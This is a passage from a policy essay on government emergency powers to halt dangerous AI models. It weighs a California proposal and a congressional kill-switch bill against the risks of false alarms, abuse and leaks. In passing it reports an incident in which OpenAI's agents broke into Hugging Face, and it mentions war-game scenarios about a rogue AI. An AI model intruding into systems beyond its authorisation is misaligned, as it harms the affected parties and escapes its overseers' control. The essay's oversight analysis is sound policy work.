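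On November 16, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published a proposal that would allow state officials to halt an AI model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court.

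An official who used this power would have to explain to a judge why a 28 percent chance was compelling evidence, and would need to know what the estimate was based on. The proposal isn't law and would need the legislature's approval.

A bill in Congress would make attribution less important. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that members of both parties introduced it in July 2026, citing the Hugging Face intrusion. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that it considers capable of catastrophic harm. On that description, the department might not need to show that a system had caused an incident. The department would still have to know which system to stop, and on July 16 nobody outside OpenAI could have worked that out.

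### False alarms, abuse and leaks

If an official halts at 28 percent in 100 such incidents, 72 of the halts would be needless. With C = 1 and d = 3, the total loss would be only slightly lower than if the official had always waited.

Repeated false alarms may also make companies slower to obey the next order to halt. If this raises C by only a fifth, the threshold becomes 29 percent and an estimate of 28 percent falls just short. The objection is therefore a serious one against full halts when the probability is close to the threshold. It is much weaker against a partial halt, whose expected cost at 28 percent was less than half that of the alternatives.

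Withholding provisional judgments wouldn't prevent false alarms either. In the Russia game at CSIS, the intelligence agencies had reached no judgment, so the players could rely only on conflicting accusations from security companies and social media posts.

Abuse is a more serious worry, because an official who already wants to stop a company could use a weak attribution as an excuse. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (October 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that many state emergency laws were written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. They often cover any man-made event that threatens life or property, and let a governor suspend regulations and take over private property.

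During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used these powers. Cato wants legislators to set limits on AI emergencies in advance, including a trigger based on objective, verifiable findings. An AI company's internal warning wouldn't be enough unless an independent party had examined it.

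This requirement would prevent some abuse, but it would slow the decision. On July 20, OpenAI's own account was the main evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, although Hugging Face's records supported it. An official who had to wait for independent investigators would have waited until late August, when METR and Redwood Research published their review.

One compromise is to let an official order a short halt on a provisional judgment, with the halt expiring after a day or two unless independent evidence supports the judgment. California's proposal would similarly require officials to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order once the imminent danger has passed, and investigate afterwards. Analysts would still be free to say what they think, because these limits apply only to what officials may do.

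Leaks are hard to prevent. A leaked page could warn a human attacker that investigators are looking for a person, damage a company that turns out to be innocent, or alarm the public. In two of RAND's four runs, players discussed what to tell people about a rogue AI. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

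Analysts can reduce the damage from a leak by leaving company names out until a match with a company's records supports them. The model page does this and gives every cause a percentage, so a newspaper that quoted it in full couldn't easily report that the government blames AI. A headline might still give the 15 percent chance of rogue AI and omit the low confidence, as headlines about the leaked assessment of Iran's nuclear program did. If the time of the next revision is at the top, anyone who sees the page a day later will at least know that a newer judgment should exist.
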